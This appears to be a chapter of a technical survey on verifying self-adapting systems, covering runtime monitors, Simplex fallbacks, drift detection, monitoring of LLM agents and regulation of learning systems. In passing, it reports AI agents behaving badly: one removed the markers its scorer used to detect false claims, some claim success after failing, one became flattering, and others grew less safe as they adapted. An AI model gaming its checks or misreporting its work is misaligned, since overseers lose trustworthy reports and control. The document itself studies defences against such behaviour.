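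Recent proposals replace the proof with tests. *SGM: A Statistical Gödel Machine* (2025) accepts a change only when a statistical test shows an improvement. It spreads an error allowance over all the changes, which limits the chance that it ever accepts one that isn't an improvement. The guarantee applies to the measured score, so it would not have prevented the agents that became better at their tasks from refusing fewer harmful requests, unless their score had included refusals.

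*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) shows that standard guarantees about learning from samples hold only if one fixed limit applies to the *capacity* of every model the agent can turn itself into. A model's capacity measures how many different patterns of answers it can fit. Without a limit, the agent could eventually memorise any set of examples, like the lookup table that passes every test. The paper proposes accepting a change only if it improves performance on separate validation data and keeps the capacity below a cap. This resembles the cap on the alarm, but the capacity of a large neural network is hard to calculate, and an agent that can download another model may escape the cap.

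The nightly check in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* is much more practical, but its 256 reserved tasks are too few to rule out rare harm. Even if none of them produced a harmful action, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful actions would be about 1.2%. If the check uses the same tasks to judge every night's edit, the agent may also gradually overfit to them.

All these gates assume that the agent can't change them. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent modify its own code and kept successful versions as starting points for further changes. Its success rate on a benchmark of software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, they asked it to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program relied on to detect false claims. The agent therefore must not be able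 to edit the scoring program or the records it reads.

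## Monitoring a running system and updating its model

A proof about an adaptation rule can fail in use because the plant or its surroundings differ from the description in the proof. A runtime monitor checks what the system actually does, so nobody has to predict which version will be running. However, the monitor may detect a problem too late to prevent harm.

### From a requirement to a verdict

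In monitoring, someone states a property, the monitor observes the *trace* (the sequence of events so far) and reaches a verdict, and a person or a program acts on the verdict.

Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, use a network of medical sensors as an example. When the central hub requests data, the thermometer must reply within two seconds, and the pulse sensor must reply within two seconds after that. Their software turns this requirement into an *observer*, a small machine with a clock and an error state. In simplified form, it works like this:

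1. The observer waits for a request.
2. When a request arrives, it starts the clock and waits for the thermometer.
3. When the thermometer replies, it restarts the clock and waits for the pulse sensor.
4. If both replies arrive in time, it goes back to waiting for a request. If either is late, it enters the error state, and a controller plans a change to the network.

The observer stores only its current state and the clock, however long the trace becomes. It doesn't depend on how the sensors work internally, so updating their software doesn't make it out of date, but a new requirement does. If a doctor adds a sensor, restarting the monitor would erase its record of which sensors have already replied. Carwehl and colleagues instead edit the observer between events and keep its progress. This was over five times faster than redeploying and restarting the monitor.

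An engineer could back up the adaptive alarm with a separate box that reads the level and sounds at 105 or more, whether the alarm's threshold is 100, 106 or 201. Capping the threshold would give the same limit only if nothing else in the program could write to it. The box needs its own working sensor and siren. If it shares a sensor with the alarm and that sensor sticks at 60, both will stay silent.

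The box leaves readings from 100 to 104 to the adaptive alarm. Setting the box to sound at 100 would cover these readings too, but the box would then be the reference model, and the adaptive alarm would be unnecessary. Monitors are therefore most useful for limits that are looser and simpler than the full specification.

### Violations that never show

"The alarm sounds at every reading of 105 or more" is a *safety property*, which means that any violation shows up in a finite trace. A single reading of 120 without an alarm violates it, whatever happens later. "Every request eventually gets a reply" is a *liveness property*. No finite trace violates it, because the reply might still come, so a monitor could wait forever without reaching a verdict.

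The usual remedy is to set a deadline, such as the two seconds for the thermometer. This changes the requirement, so a reply after 2.1 seconds counts as a failure even if the delay does no harm.

*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) describes another way to test a deterministic system with a known limit on its number of states. The tester repeats a cycle of inputs during which the awaited reply never comes. If the system goes through the cycle more times than it has states, it must have started two rounds in the same state, so it could continue like this forever. If the limit is unknown, r repetitions show only that there is an error or that the system has more than r states. An adaptive system may start each round in a new state, so a hundred identical rounds are weak evidence of what it will do in the next one.

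### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture combines a monitor with a way to act on what it detects. Crenshaw (2008) credits it to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, the plant is normally run by a complex controller that has not been fully verified. When a verified switch detects danger, it transfers control to a verified fallback. In Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

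The switch has to act while the fallback can still recover. Suppose a learning controller drives a vehicle towards a wall. Let v be its speed, d its distance from the wall, a the greatest acceleration the engine can produce, b the fallback's braking rate and T the time between checks. The switch can leave the learning controller in charge until the next check only if

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

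The first two terms add up to the furthest the vehicle can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it may then need to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a = 2, b = 5 and T = 0.1, the limit is 2.0 + 40.8 = 42.8 metres. A switch set to 40 metres, the braking distance from 20 metres per second, would act too late. A vehicle 40.5 metres away at one check may be 38.5 metres away at the next and need 40.8 metres to stop.

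This rule maintains an invariant, which is that the vehicle always has room to stop. The learning controller's parameters don't appear in the formula, so the guarantee covers every version of it, including ones that don't exist yet. The guarantee depends on three premises instead:

- The hazard is observable. A sensor that overstates the distance by three metres uses up the whole margin between 40 and 42.8.
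- The fallback is safe. If a wet road reduces b to 3, the vehicle needs 70 metres. A switch still set for a dry road could let it hit the wall at about 13 metres per second.
- There is time to switch. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the vehicle needs about another ten metres.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical faults can change a plant's dynamics, and that the original Simplex design may then no longer work. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but argues that the architecture prevents this from affecting safety. That argument holds only while all three premises are true.

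Some actions can't be undone. An AI agent can't unsend an email, for example, so a monitor has to check the message before the agent sends it.

The fallback doesn't always need its own proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with runtime checks. In the vehicle example, the switch could calculate a complete braking plan for the position the next command would lead to. If the plan stops the vehicle in time, the switch allows the command and stores the plan. Otherwise it follows the last stored plan. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept simulated groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The switch's predictions still require an accurate model of the vehicle.

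In the original architecture, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain the neural controller while the system runs and later return control to it. They tried this on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas. The switch limits the retrained controller just as it limited the original controller.

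### Trials on aircraft

The US Air Force tests AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16 with human pilots on board. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits to keep it within a safe range. Engineers first proved the system in the late 1990s and left its core unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. This fits the Simplex argument well, because the limits concern the aircraft and apply to any controller.

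The human pilots can also disengage the AI themselves, but according to Edwards Air Force Base, they never had to in the dogfights. That is encouraging about the AI but is little evidence about the safety system, because the automatic trips are separate from the pilots' switch. The pilots' record doesn't show how often the trips intervened or whether they would have acted in time.

Assured Autonomy describes a more direct test of a monitor. Researchers simulated a defect in a learned component of Boeing's automatic taxiing system, and the monitor intervened and kept the system safe. This test shows that the monitor can work, but researchers would need to test many defects to estimate its detection rate and many ordinary runs to measure false alarms.

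Ancel et al. (2024) flew drones with safety software that ran independently of the unassured autopilot. The software assessed risk during flight and could carry out an emergency procedure by itself or through the pilot.

### Learning a model of a black box

A monitor observes only the events that occur. To find out what else a system could do, a tester can learn a model of it from experiments and give the model to a model checker. This is the idea behind *black box checking*, which Peled and colleagues introduced in 1999.

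Suppose the tester wants to know whether the bar can open for two pushes in a row on the faulty turnstile that remembers up to two coins. As before, c is a coin and p is a push.

1. **Learn.** The machine gives the same outputs as an ordinary turnstile on pp, ccp and cpp, so the first learned model is an ordinary turnstile with two states.
2. **Check.** The model checker finds no way for this model to open twice in a row.
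3. **Compare.** The model may be wrong, so the tester runs a W-method suite. On ccpp the bar opens twice, but the model predicts that it will open once.
4. **Revise.** The learner now knows that one coin and two coins lead to different states, and it adds a third state. The model checker reports ccpp as a violation, and the real machine confirms it.

When the real machine doesn't behave as a reported violation predicts, the mistake is in the model. The learner can use the failed prediction to correct it.

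Like the W-method, this method needs a limit on the number of states and a reliable reset. The system must also be deterministic. If the system has an error, the time to find it depends on the system's actual size, even if the assumed limit is much larger. If there is no error, the tester must run the W-method suite for the full limit. Peled and colleagues reported no experiments, but they proved that for almost all randomly generated machines, the method finds an error in a reasonable time.

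### Starting from the old model

After a small update, most of the old model is probably still right. *Adaptive Model Checking* (Groce, Peled and Yannakakis, 2006) therefore starts learning from the old model instead of an empty one. The learner reuses the old model's *access sequences*, which lead to each known state, and its *separating sequences*, which distinguish the states. It repeats the experiments on the current system, so an outdated sequence can waste time but can't introduce a false result.

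They tested this on two models of a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent between computer memories, one with 529 states and the other with 136. They altered the model that the learner started from and chose properties that the system violated. The table gives the time in seconds until the method found the violation.

| System and property | From scratch | Old access sequences | Old separating sequences | Both |
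|---|---|---|---|---|
| 529 states, first property | 1,234 | 423 | 682 | 195 |
| 529 states, second property | 934 | 424 | 674 | 198 |
| 136 states, first property | 913 | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| 136 states, second property | 13,917 | 14 | 14 | 7 |

Using both kinds of sequence was about 5 to 2,000 times faster than starting from scratch. The paper's text gives a range of 2.2 to 100, which doesn't match its tables. But learning from scratch often found an error while its model was still small, so its counterexamples were shorter and probably easier to understand. For the first property of the smaller system, the counterexample had 25 inputs instead of 114.

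These are good results for one protocol and one sort of change. Groce and colleagues made alterations that kept the number of states the same. They say that added functions are harder, because the old separating sequences may fail to tell new states apart. Their worst case is a system that behaves as before but now requires a security code first, so every old access sequence fails. All the properties were false, so the experiments also don't show how long it takes to establish that an updated system has no error.

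Steady change is a more basic problem, because the learner treats the results of many experiments as coming from one machine. Suppose nobody can reset the adaptive alarm. It sounds at 100 in one experiment, and after a near miss it stays silent at 100 in the next. No deterministic model fits both results if both experiments are assumed to start from the same state. If the learner never repeats a reading, the conflict won't appear in the results, and the learner may build a model that doesn't match the alarm at any point in time.

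Experimenting on a copy avoids this, but the original may change before the model is ready. Suppose it changes at random, once every ten minutes on average. The 195-second update in the table would finish before the next change about 72% of the time, compared with 13% for learning from scratch. Even a model finished in time would be out of date about ten minutes later, on average.

### Verification as a continuing process

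Researchers on self-adaptive software have proposed verifying systems while they run. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) calls for people and the system to keep producing new evidence for as long as the system is in use. One problem it lists is *model drift*, where the system adapts and its model no longer describes it. The paper requires that new evidence be ready before the system does anything the old evidence didn't cover, and that producing it not slow the system down. The tools also need checking, including any model checker that runs during operation.

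Verifying during operation also has the advantage of leaving far fewer cases to consider. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, note that many quantities unknown during development have definite values once the system is running.

In *ActivFORMS*, Weyns and Iftikhar (2019) built and measured such a system. It manages a network of 15 battery-powered radio sensors that monitor buildings at a university in Leuven. Every 9.5 minutes, a feedback loop measures conditions such as interference and chooses among 216 network configurations. The researchers model-checked the feedback loop before installing it. The software runs the verified model directly, which avoids mistakes from translating it into code. The guarantee still assumes that the program running the model is correct.

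ActivFORMS chooses a configuration using *statistical model checking*, which simulates each option many times to estimate how many data packets it would lose and how much energy the sensors would use. The evaluation compared this method, over 12-hour runs, with exhaustive verification and with the common practice of transmitting everything at full power along every route.

| Method | Packets lost | Energy used (coulombs) | Time per adaptation |
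|---|---|---|---|
| Full power, no adaptation | 2.6% | 17.2 | None |
| ActivFORMS | 4.9% | 12.5 | 37 seconds |
| Exhaustive verification | 6.1% | 13.3 | 8 minutes |

ActivFORMS used 27% less energy than the full-power network but lost almost twice as many packets. Exhaustive verification did worse on both measures because it could check only about eight of the 216 options within the eight-minute limit, whereas ActivFORMS estimated the results of all of them approximately.

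The method runs out of time as networks grow. With 20 sensors there are 1,296 options, and checking them all would take 3.6 minutes. With 25 sensors there are 7,776, which would take 26 minutes, or 6.5 minutes with less precise estimates.

The approach works only if the environment changes much more slowly than the software can verify and adapt. If interference changed every 20 seconds, a choice that took 37 seconds would suit conditions that had already passed. Weyns and Iftikhar state this premise and several others, including that engineers know the probability distributions of the uncertain quantities and that a safe default exists for when adaptation fails. The current software doesn't handle properties that involve rare events, which rules out many safety requirements. The estimates are only as accurate as the models behind them, so Weyns and Iftikhar also tested the network in operation.

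### Drift detectors

A *drift detector* is cheaper than repeated verification. It follows a statistic, such as the error rate, and raises an alarm when the statistic seems to have changed. Suppose a system makes 500 decisions a day, normally gets 1% of them wrong, and the detector raises an alarm on any day with 12 or more errors. If errors are independent, it behaves as follows:

| Error rate | Chance of an alarm each day | Average wait for an alarm |
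|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 0.5% | 192 days |
| 1.2% | 1.9% | 51 days |
| 3% | 82% | 1.2 days |

The detector catches a tripled error rate almost at once, but it usually takes weeks to catch a rise to 1.2%. Lowering the limit to ten errors would raise the daily chance of catching the tripled rate to 93%, but it would also cause a false alarm every 32 days.

E. S. Page's cumulative-sum method, from 1954, updates a score after every decision rather than at the end of the day. To detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%, the method adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10 to the score for each error and subtracts ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.02 for each correct decision, without letting the score fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit h. False alarms are at least e^h decisions apart on average, and the delay after the rate rises to 3% is roughly h/0.013 decisions. With h = 11.5,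 false alarms are at least 197 days apart on average and the delay is about 1.7 days. Doubling the time between false alarms adds only about 50 decisions to the delay.

Both detectors require a record of which decisions were wrong, and for a spam filter or a medical system that information may arrive weeks later or never. A detector that uses only the inputs doesn't need this information, but it detects changes in the operational profile and can miss a change in the system itself.

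Slow adaptation is the hardest case to detect. If the detector compares each week with the week before, a system that gets slightly worse every week may never trigger it. The adaptive alarm has the same flaw, because it also uses recent behavior as its baseline. A fixed baseline avoids this, but a system that is supposed to change will also depart from it.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, considers how to monitor a drift detector. A simple logic about past events can express the requirement "a drift alarm fires within k steps", so an ordinary observer can check it as long as something records when the drift began. Expressing a limit on the rate of false alarms requires a richer language that supports counting.

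### Monitors for AI agents

Agents based on language models are too complex to verify statically, and they often plan as they go. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends monitoring them at runtime. According to *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a monitor can observe a model's outputs and perhaps a few internal signals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, but never its full reasoning.

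Monitoring is rarely too slow. The monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) took a median of 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds for the language model. Monitors can also be tested against a reference. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) compared one with MonPoly, an established tool, on 18 medical-evacuation traces, and both reported violations at the same six of 32 points. This comparison helps check for coding mistakes, but two of the rules never fired because no attack in the traces broke them.

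False alarms are a bigger problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites work in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded traces but fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in a thousand were an attack, operators would see about 290 false alarms for each attack. Some monitors do far better in narrower settings. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that a monitor called ProbGuard gave 15.84 seconds' warning in autonomous driving without false alarms.

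Recorded traces also leave out how the agent reacts to the monitor. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays them so that every monitor checks the same behaviour, without the effects of chance and adaptation. That makes the comparison fair, but it can't show what an agent would try after a monitor blocked it. An agent that learns from being blocked might find a harmful route that the monitor doesn't cover.

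*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success when they have failed. A simple detector that flagged 10% of runs for human review found 72% of these cases, while the best language-model judge found 13% at the same flag rate. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms, so the paper recommends using it to choose which runs people should review, not to act on its own. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, one layer of the monitor did worse than chance, partly because it mistook list numbers and parts of dates for data.

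*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compares a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour with fixed checks on the agent's results. The behavioural monitor caught 54% of failures and raised a false alarm on 11 of 63 successful runs. The fixed checks caught 60%, or 96% with an additional check of coverage, and raised no false alarms. On fresh tasks, they caught 93% with that addition and raised no false alarms in 64 successful runs, though by the zero-failure formula the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.6%. The fixed checks found all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of eight hallucinated answers. The behavioural monitor missed all five failures in which the agent's answers lost their connection to its sources.

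The behavioural monitor also needs a sample of at least 15 successful runs from each deployment to learn what is normal. If an agent's memory changes its behaviour, that sample goes out of date. The monitor will then raise more false alarms or, if it keeps learning, may start to treat the new behaviour as normal even if it is unsafe. A check that an invoice adds up doesn't have this weakness, because the correct total doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

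## Freezing the system or approving its changes in advance

Test results and baselines stay relevant if the system stays the same. Regulators have therefore mostly required the system in use to be the one that was tested, rather than asking engineers to predict what an adaptive system will become. A developer can meet this requirement by *freezing* the system, which means switching off its adaptation rule before release, or by treating every change as a new version that must pass tests before anyone uses it.

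The system can still improve, but the developer now decides when it changes. For example, the alarm's engineers could study a month of readings, conclude that the tank is safe up to 101, raise the threshold to 102 in both the reference and the alarm, and run all 201 tests before installing the new version. Many existing rules assume something like this. Among those assumptions, a US government request for information in the Federal Register (2025) lists testing and approval methods designed for static products rather than continuously learning systems.

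### Aviation: approval for frozen models

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning. The guidance covers models that learn offline and are "frozen" when EASA approves them, but leaves out online learning, in which a model keeps learning in operation. A company whose controller learns in flight therefore can't look up what evidence EASA would accept, although the omission isn't a legal ban.

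EASA does not yet accept even frozen models for the most critical jobs in aviation. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it wouldn't affect safety. EASA will initially accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D. It says it has little operating experience with such systems and that nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives. Freezing keeps the tested version in service, but the developer still has to show that this version works on new inputs.

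The industry standard is stricter about learning in operation. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft by SAE International and EUROCAE, limits the standard to non-adaptive models that learn offline and lists preventing online learning among the ways to reduce risk. Once in service, a model is treated as ordinary software, which is qualified if it is correct and not otherwise. For air traffic systems, the draft covers one assurance level higher than EASA initially accepts.

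| Text | Status | Learning covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Supervised and unsupervised, offline only |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| SAE/EUROCAE ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised, offline only |

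None of the three drafts is final. The first ballot on the SAE/EUROCAE standard drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page is six months later than the one in the 2025 presentation. The terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* base the new rules on Issue 02. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

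EASA (2026) announced that the June 2026 draft covers *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error. A developer can do all the trial and error in a simulator and freeze the result, so the draft isn't necessarily a move towards learning in service, which the announcement doesn't mention.

A frozen model can also encounter conditions that its tests didn't cover. EASA's Issue 02 therefore asks applicants to define an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. Developers use this domain to choose training data and later to check that operational data still fall within it. An EASA conference paper (2026) also lists configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use, as part of the evidence for an AI system.

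### Medicine: changes agreed in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide on the most common kind of submission within 90 days of review time. A company that made such a change every week would have about 13 submissions under review at once.

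Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let manufacturers avoid some of these submissions. The manufacturer describes the future changes in a *predetermined change control plan*, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make them later without asking again. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into these parts:

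- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes. It states whether people or software will make them, and whether every device will change in the same way.
- The *modification protocol* sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

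The FDA approves the plan's procedure for making changes without seeing the versions it will produce. If a retrained version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer still needs to make a submission for a new intended use, or for a change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission too, because otherwise the manufacturer could lower a pass mark whenever a version missed it.

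Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with a plan for changes approved in advance. The software guides a nurse or doctor in moving an ultrasound probe to get standard views of an adult's heart. In one of the studies behind the authorisation, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise used it to capture images, and five cardiologists judged the quality of the images. At first the software worked with one manufacturer's ultrasound machine.

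Suppose, as a made-up example that isn't in its actual plan, the company wanted to support a second machine. The description would specify which machines qualify. The protocol might require testing the retrained software on scans from 200 patients who weren't in the training data, and require that its share of usable images be no more than two percentage points below the approved version's. If the software passed, the company would record the results and release it. The company would probably need a new submission to guide scans of children's hearts, even if the software did well in tests, because children are a different group of patients.

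The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, so it doesn't rule out devices that learn in use. But the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so stating that the device will learn from its patients isn't specific enough.

### The EU AI Act and systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act also lets providers describe changes in advance. Before it goes on the market, a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must go through a *conformity assessment* to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, it needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

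For systems that continue to learn while on the market, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance that were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and included in the technical documentation.

The provider of an alarm whose threshold can't rise above 105 could meet this condition fairly easily by documenting the cap and the five readings at which the alarm may stay silent. For the alarm without a cap, "the threshold will rise after near misses" describes the change but hardly determines the alarm's performance. It is less clear what the provider of an agent that writes its own notes could document. If "the agent will remember useful strategies" were enough, the exemption would cover almost anything.

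Article 15 deals with *feedback loops*, where a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects loan applicants from one district. The bank never finds out whether they would have repaid, so the next round of training data contains no evidence of the mistake. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and take measures against any loops that remain. For example, the bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants that the model would reject.

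These duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system already on the market when the duties begin generally falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives some providers a reason not to change old systems.

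### Assessment that repeats

The standards body ETSI published a specification in January 2026, TS 104 008, for checking systems that change too often for an occasional audit. Its method is called continuous auditing-based conformity assessment, and ETSI presents it as support for organisations preparing for the AI Act. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes how it works:

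1. The provider collects the requirements that apply to the system, from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies.
2. It turns them into risks, measurements and thresholds that software can check. "The system must be accurate" might become "at most 2% errors on last week's labelled cases".
3. A trigger starts an assessment. It can be a date in a schedule or an event, such as a model update, drift in the data or an unusual drop in performance.
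4. Software gathers evidence from logs, test results, model parameters and data samples, and compares it with the thresholds.
5. The system's conformity status is updated, with links to the evidence. If someone makes a correction, the next assessment measures whether it worked.

The provider can judge the results itself or give outside auditors access to the reports and evidence. Certification bodies can use the same evidence. Named people are responsible for decisions about each system's risks.

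A developer's update is an obvious trigger for reassessment, but a system that adapts a little with every input has no such trigger. Reassessment then depends on a schedule or on someone noticing drift, so a harmful change can continue until the next check. The choice of measurements matters even more. A weekly test that resets the adaptive alarm to 100 would pass every time, while comparing the alarm's actual responses with the reference would reveal the missed alarms. The provider manages the step that turns requirements into measurements, so an outside auditor should examine that step as well as the results.

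### Rerunning old tests

All these schemes require testing the new version. *Regression testing* means rerunning earlier tests after a change to find out whether anything has stopped working.

Developers of ordinary software can often skip some of the tests after a change. If a tool records which lines of code each test runs, a deterministic test that never reaches the changed lines should give the same result as before, provided nothing else has changed. This rarely works for a neural network. Retraining usually changes most of the weights, and every input passes through them, so any answer may change. The developer has to rerun the whole suite, several times if the answers vary at random.

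An overall score can hide a lot of change. Suppose the old version passes 900 of 1,000 tests and the new one passes 910. The new version may have fixed 50 failures and broken 40 cases that used to pass. The higher score won't matter much to customers who relied on those 40. The improvement may also be due to chance. If the update was equally likely to fix or break each of the 90 tests that changed, fixes and breakages would differ by ten or more, in either direction, about 34% of the time.

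Recent models have shown such regressions. PersonQA is OpenAI's set of questions about public figures. In its April 2025 system card for the models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Correct answers | Made-up answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (earlier model) | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A suite that counted only correct answers would have shown a clear improvement over o1. The comparison with o4-mini is less fair because o4-mini is a smaller model. Google reported in 2025 that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on its automated safety tests, by 4.1% for text and 9.6% for images. It attributed part of the decline to false positives in the tests.

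These suites contained the tests that exposed the problem, but the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 did not include one for flattery. The update made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It also thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

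Old tests are especially weak when an update adds an ability. If the alarm's developers add a temperature sensor, all 201 old tests can pass even though none of them includes a temperature. The reference doesn't cover temperature either, so someone has to extend it before anyone can write new tests.

If a test suite never changes, developers also end up selecting versions that happen to do well on it. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate versions, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and keeps the one that does best on a fixed set of 1,000 tests. If their results vary independently, the winner will score about 91.8% on average, although it is no better than the others. The next round starts from this version, and the score may rise another point or two in the same way. Held-out tests reduce the problem if developers replace them regularly. Developers should also keep some old tests, because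 a completely new suite can't show whether an existing ability has got worse.

### The price of standing still

A frozen system gets worse as the world moves away from its training data. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a widely used model that warned staff at the University of Michigan's hospital about possible sepsis. The hospital had to switch it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model, which had not been changed, was raising spurious alerts.

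Frequent updates avoid this but cost more to test. Let R be the cost of testing and releasing one update, and suppose that the weekly cost of errors rises by c for each week since the last update. With an update every n weeks, the average weekly cost is

R/n + cn/2,

which is lowest when n = √(2R/c). If R is $20,000 and c is $400, the best interval is ten weeks, at an average cost of $4,000 a week. Weekly updates would cost $20,200 and yearly ones about $10,800. Making the tests four times as expensive only doubles the best interval.

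This formula is too simple for safety decisions because it assumes that the world changes steadily and that every update works. A new kind of attack may need a fix the same day, and a rule that requires ten weeks of testing would keep the tested version in use while users remained exposed. Regulators could allow emergency changes after a smaller set of tests, as long as the full suite follows.

Reviewers' time is harder to add than computer time. If a company's agents propose 200 changes to their own instructions each week and each takes half an hour to review, the company needs 100 hours of careful reading a week. If it has only one reviewer, that person will probably approve all 200 without reading most of them carefully. Automated tests can filter out the obvious failures, but the company may still have to limit how many changes the agents can propose.

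### Frozen weights and changing memories

Freezing the language model's weights isn't enough to freeze an AI agent. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested became much less safe after writing notes on its own work. Under a rule based only on whether the model was frozen, the agent would have counted as the same version before and after it wrote the notes.

The rule therefore also has to cover the agent's instructions, notes and scripts. Outside changes matter too, such as changes to the tools the agent calls or to a supplier's model. The developer can record a *hash* of the files with the test results. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if the files do, so if it later differs, the files have changed since the test. This doesn't work for a supplier's model, whose files the developer can't see, or for web pages that the agent reads.

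The developer could also clear the agent's memory after every job. That restores the tested version, but the customer has to explain the same preferences every time. Alternatively, the developer could keep the memory read-only during jobs, collect proposed notes separately, and add them in a release that goes through the usual tests. This is practical for notes that all customers share, but not for each customer's private notes.

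Restricting what the agent can store makes this more manageable. Suppose it can remember only which of 20 languages, two systems of units and three levels of formality a customer prefers. There are then 120 possible memories, and the developer can run the safety tests with each one before release. The agent can still adapt to its customers, but only in ways that have been tested. Adding a free-text box for "other preferences" would again allow more possible memories than the developer could test.
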